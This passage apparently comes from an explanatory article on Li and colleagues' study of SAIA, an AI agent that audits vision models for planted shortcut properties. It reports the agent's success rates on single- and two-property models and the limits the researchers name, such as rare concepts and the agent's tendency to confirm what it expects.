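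Each model simulated a shortcut by combining an object detector with a second network that lowered the score if the planted property was missing. Such a clean rule is probably easier to find than one learned during training. The properties were also easy to put into words, and the benchmark did not include a faint blur.

Ten further models each depended on two properties. Five required both, as with a wooden bench on a beach, and the other five required only one of the two. SAIA found both properties in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. An otherwise similar agent that did not check its own conclusions never found both.

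Li and colleagues suggest that SAIA did badly on the second group because it stopped after finding one property. Each group had only five models, and SAIA succeeded on four in the first and one in the second. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so newer models may do better.

The researchers name two limits that better reasoning alone would not remove. The image generator has to be able to draw the property, which is harder for rare concepts. The agent also tends to test what it already expects. Its descriptions were less accurate for models that behave unusually, such as an apron detector that responds only when a man wears the apron.
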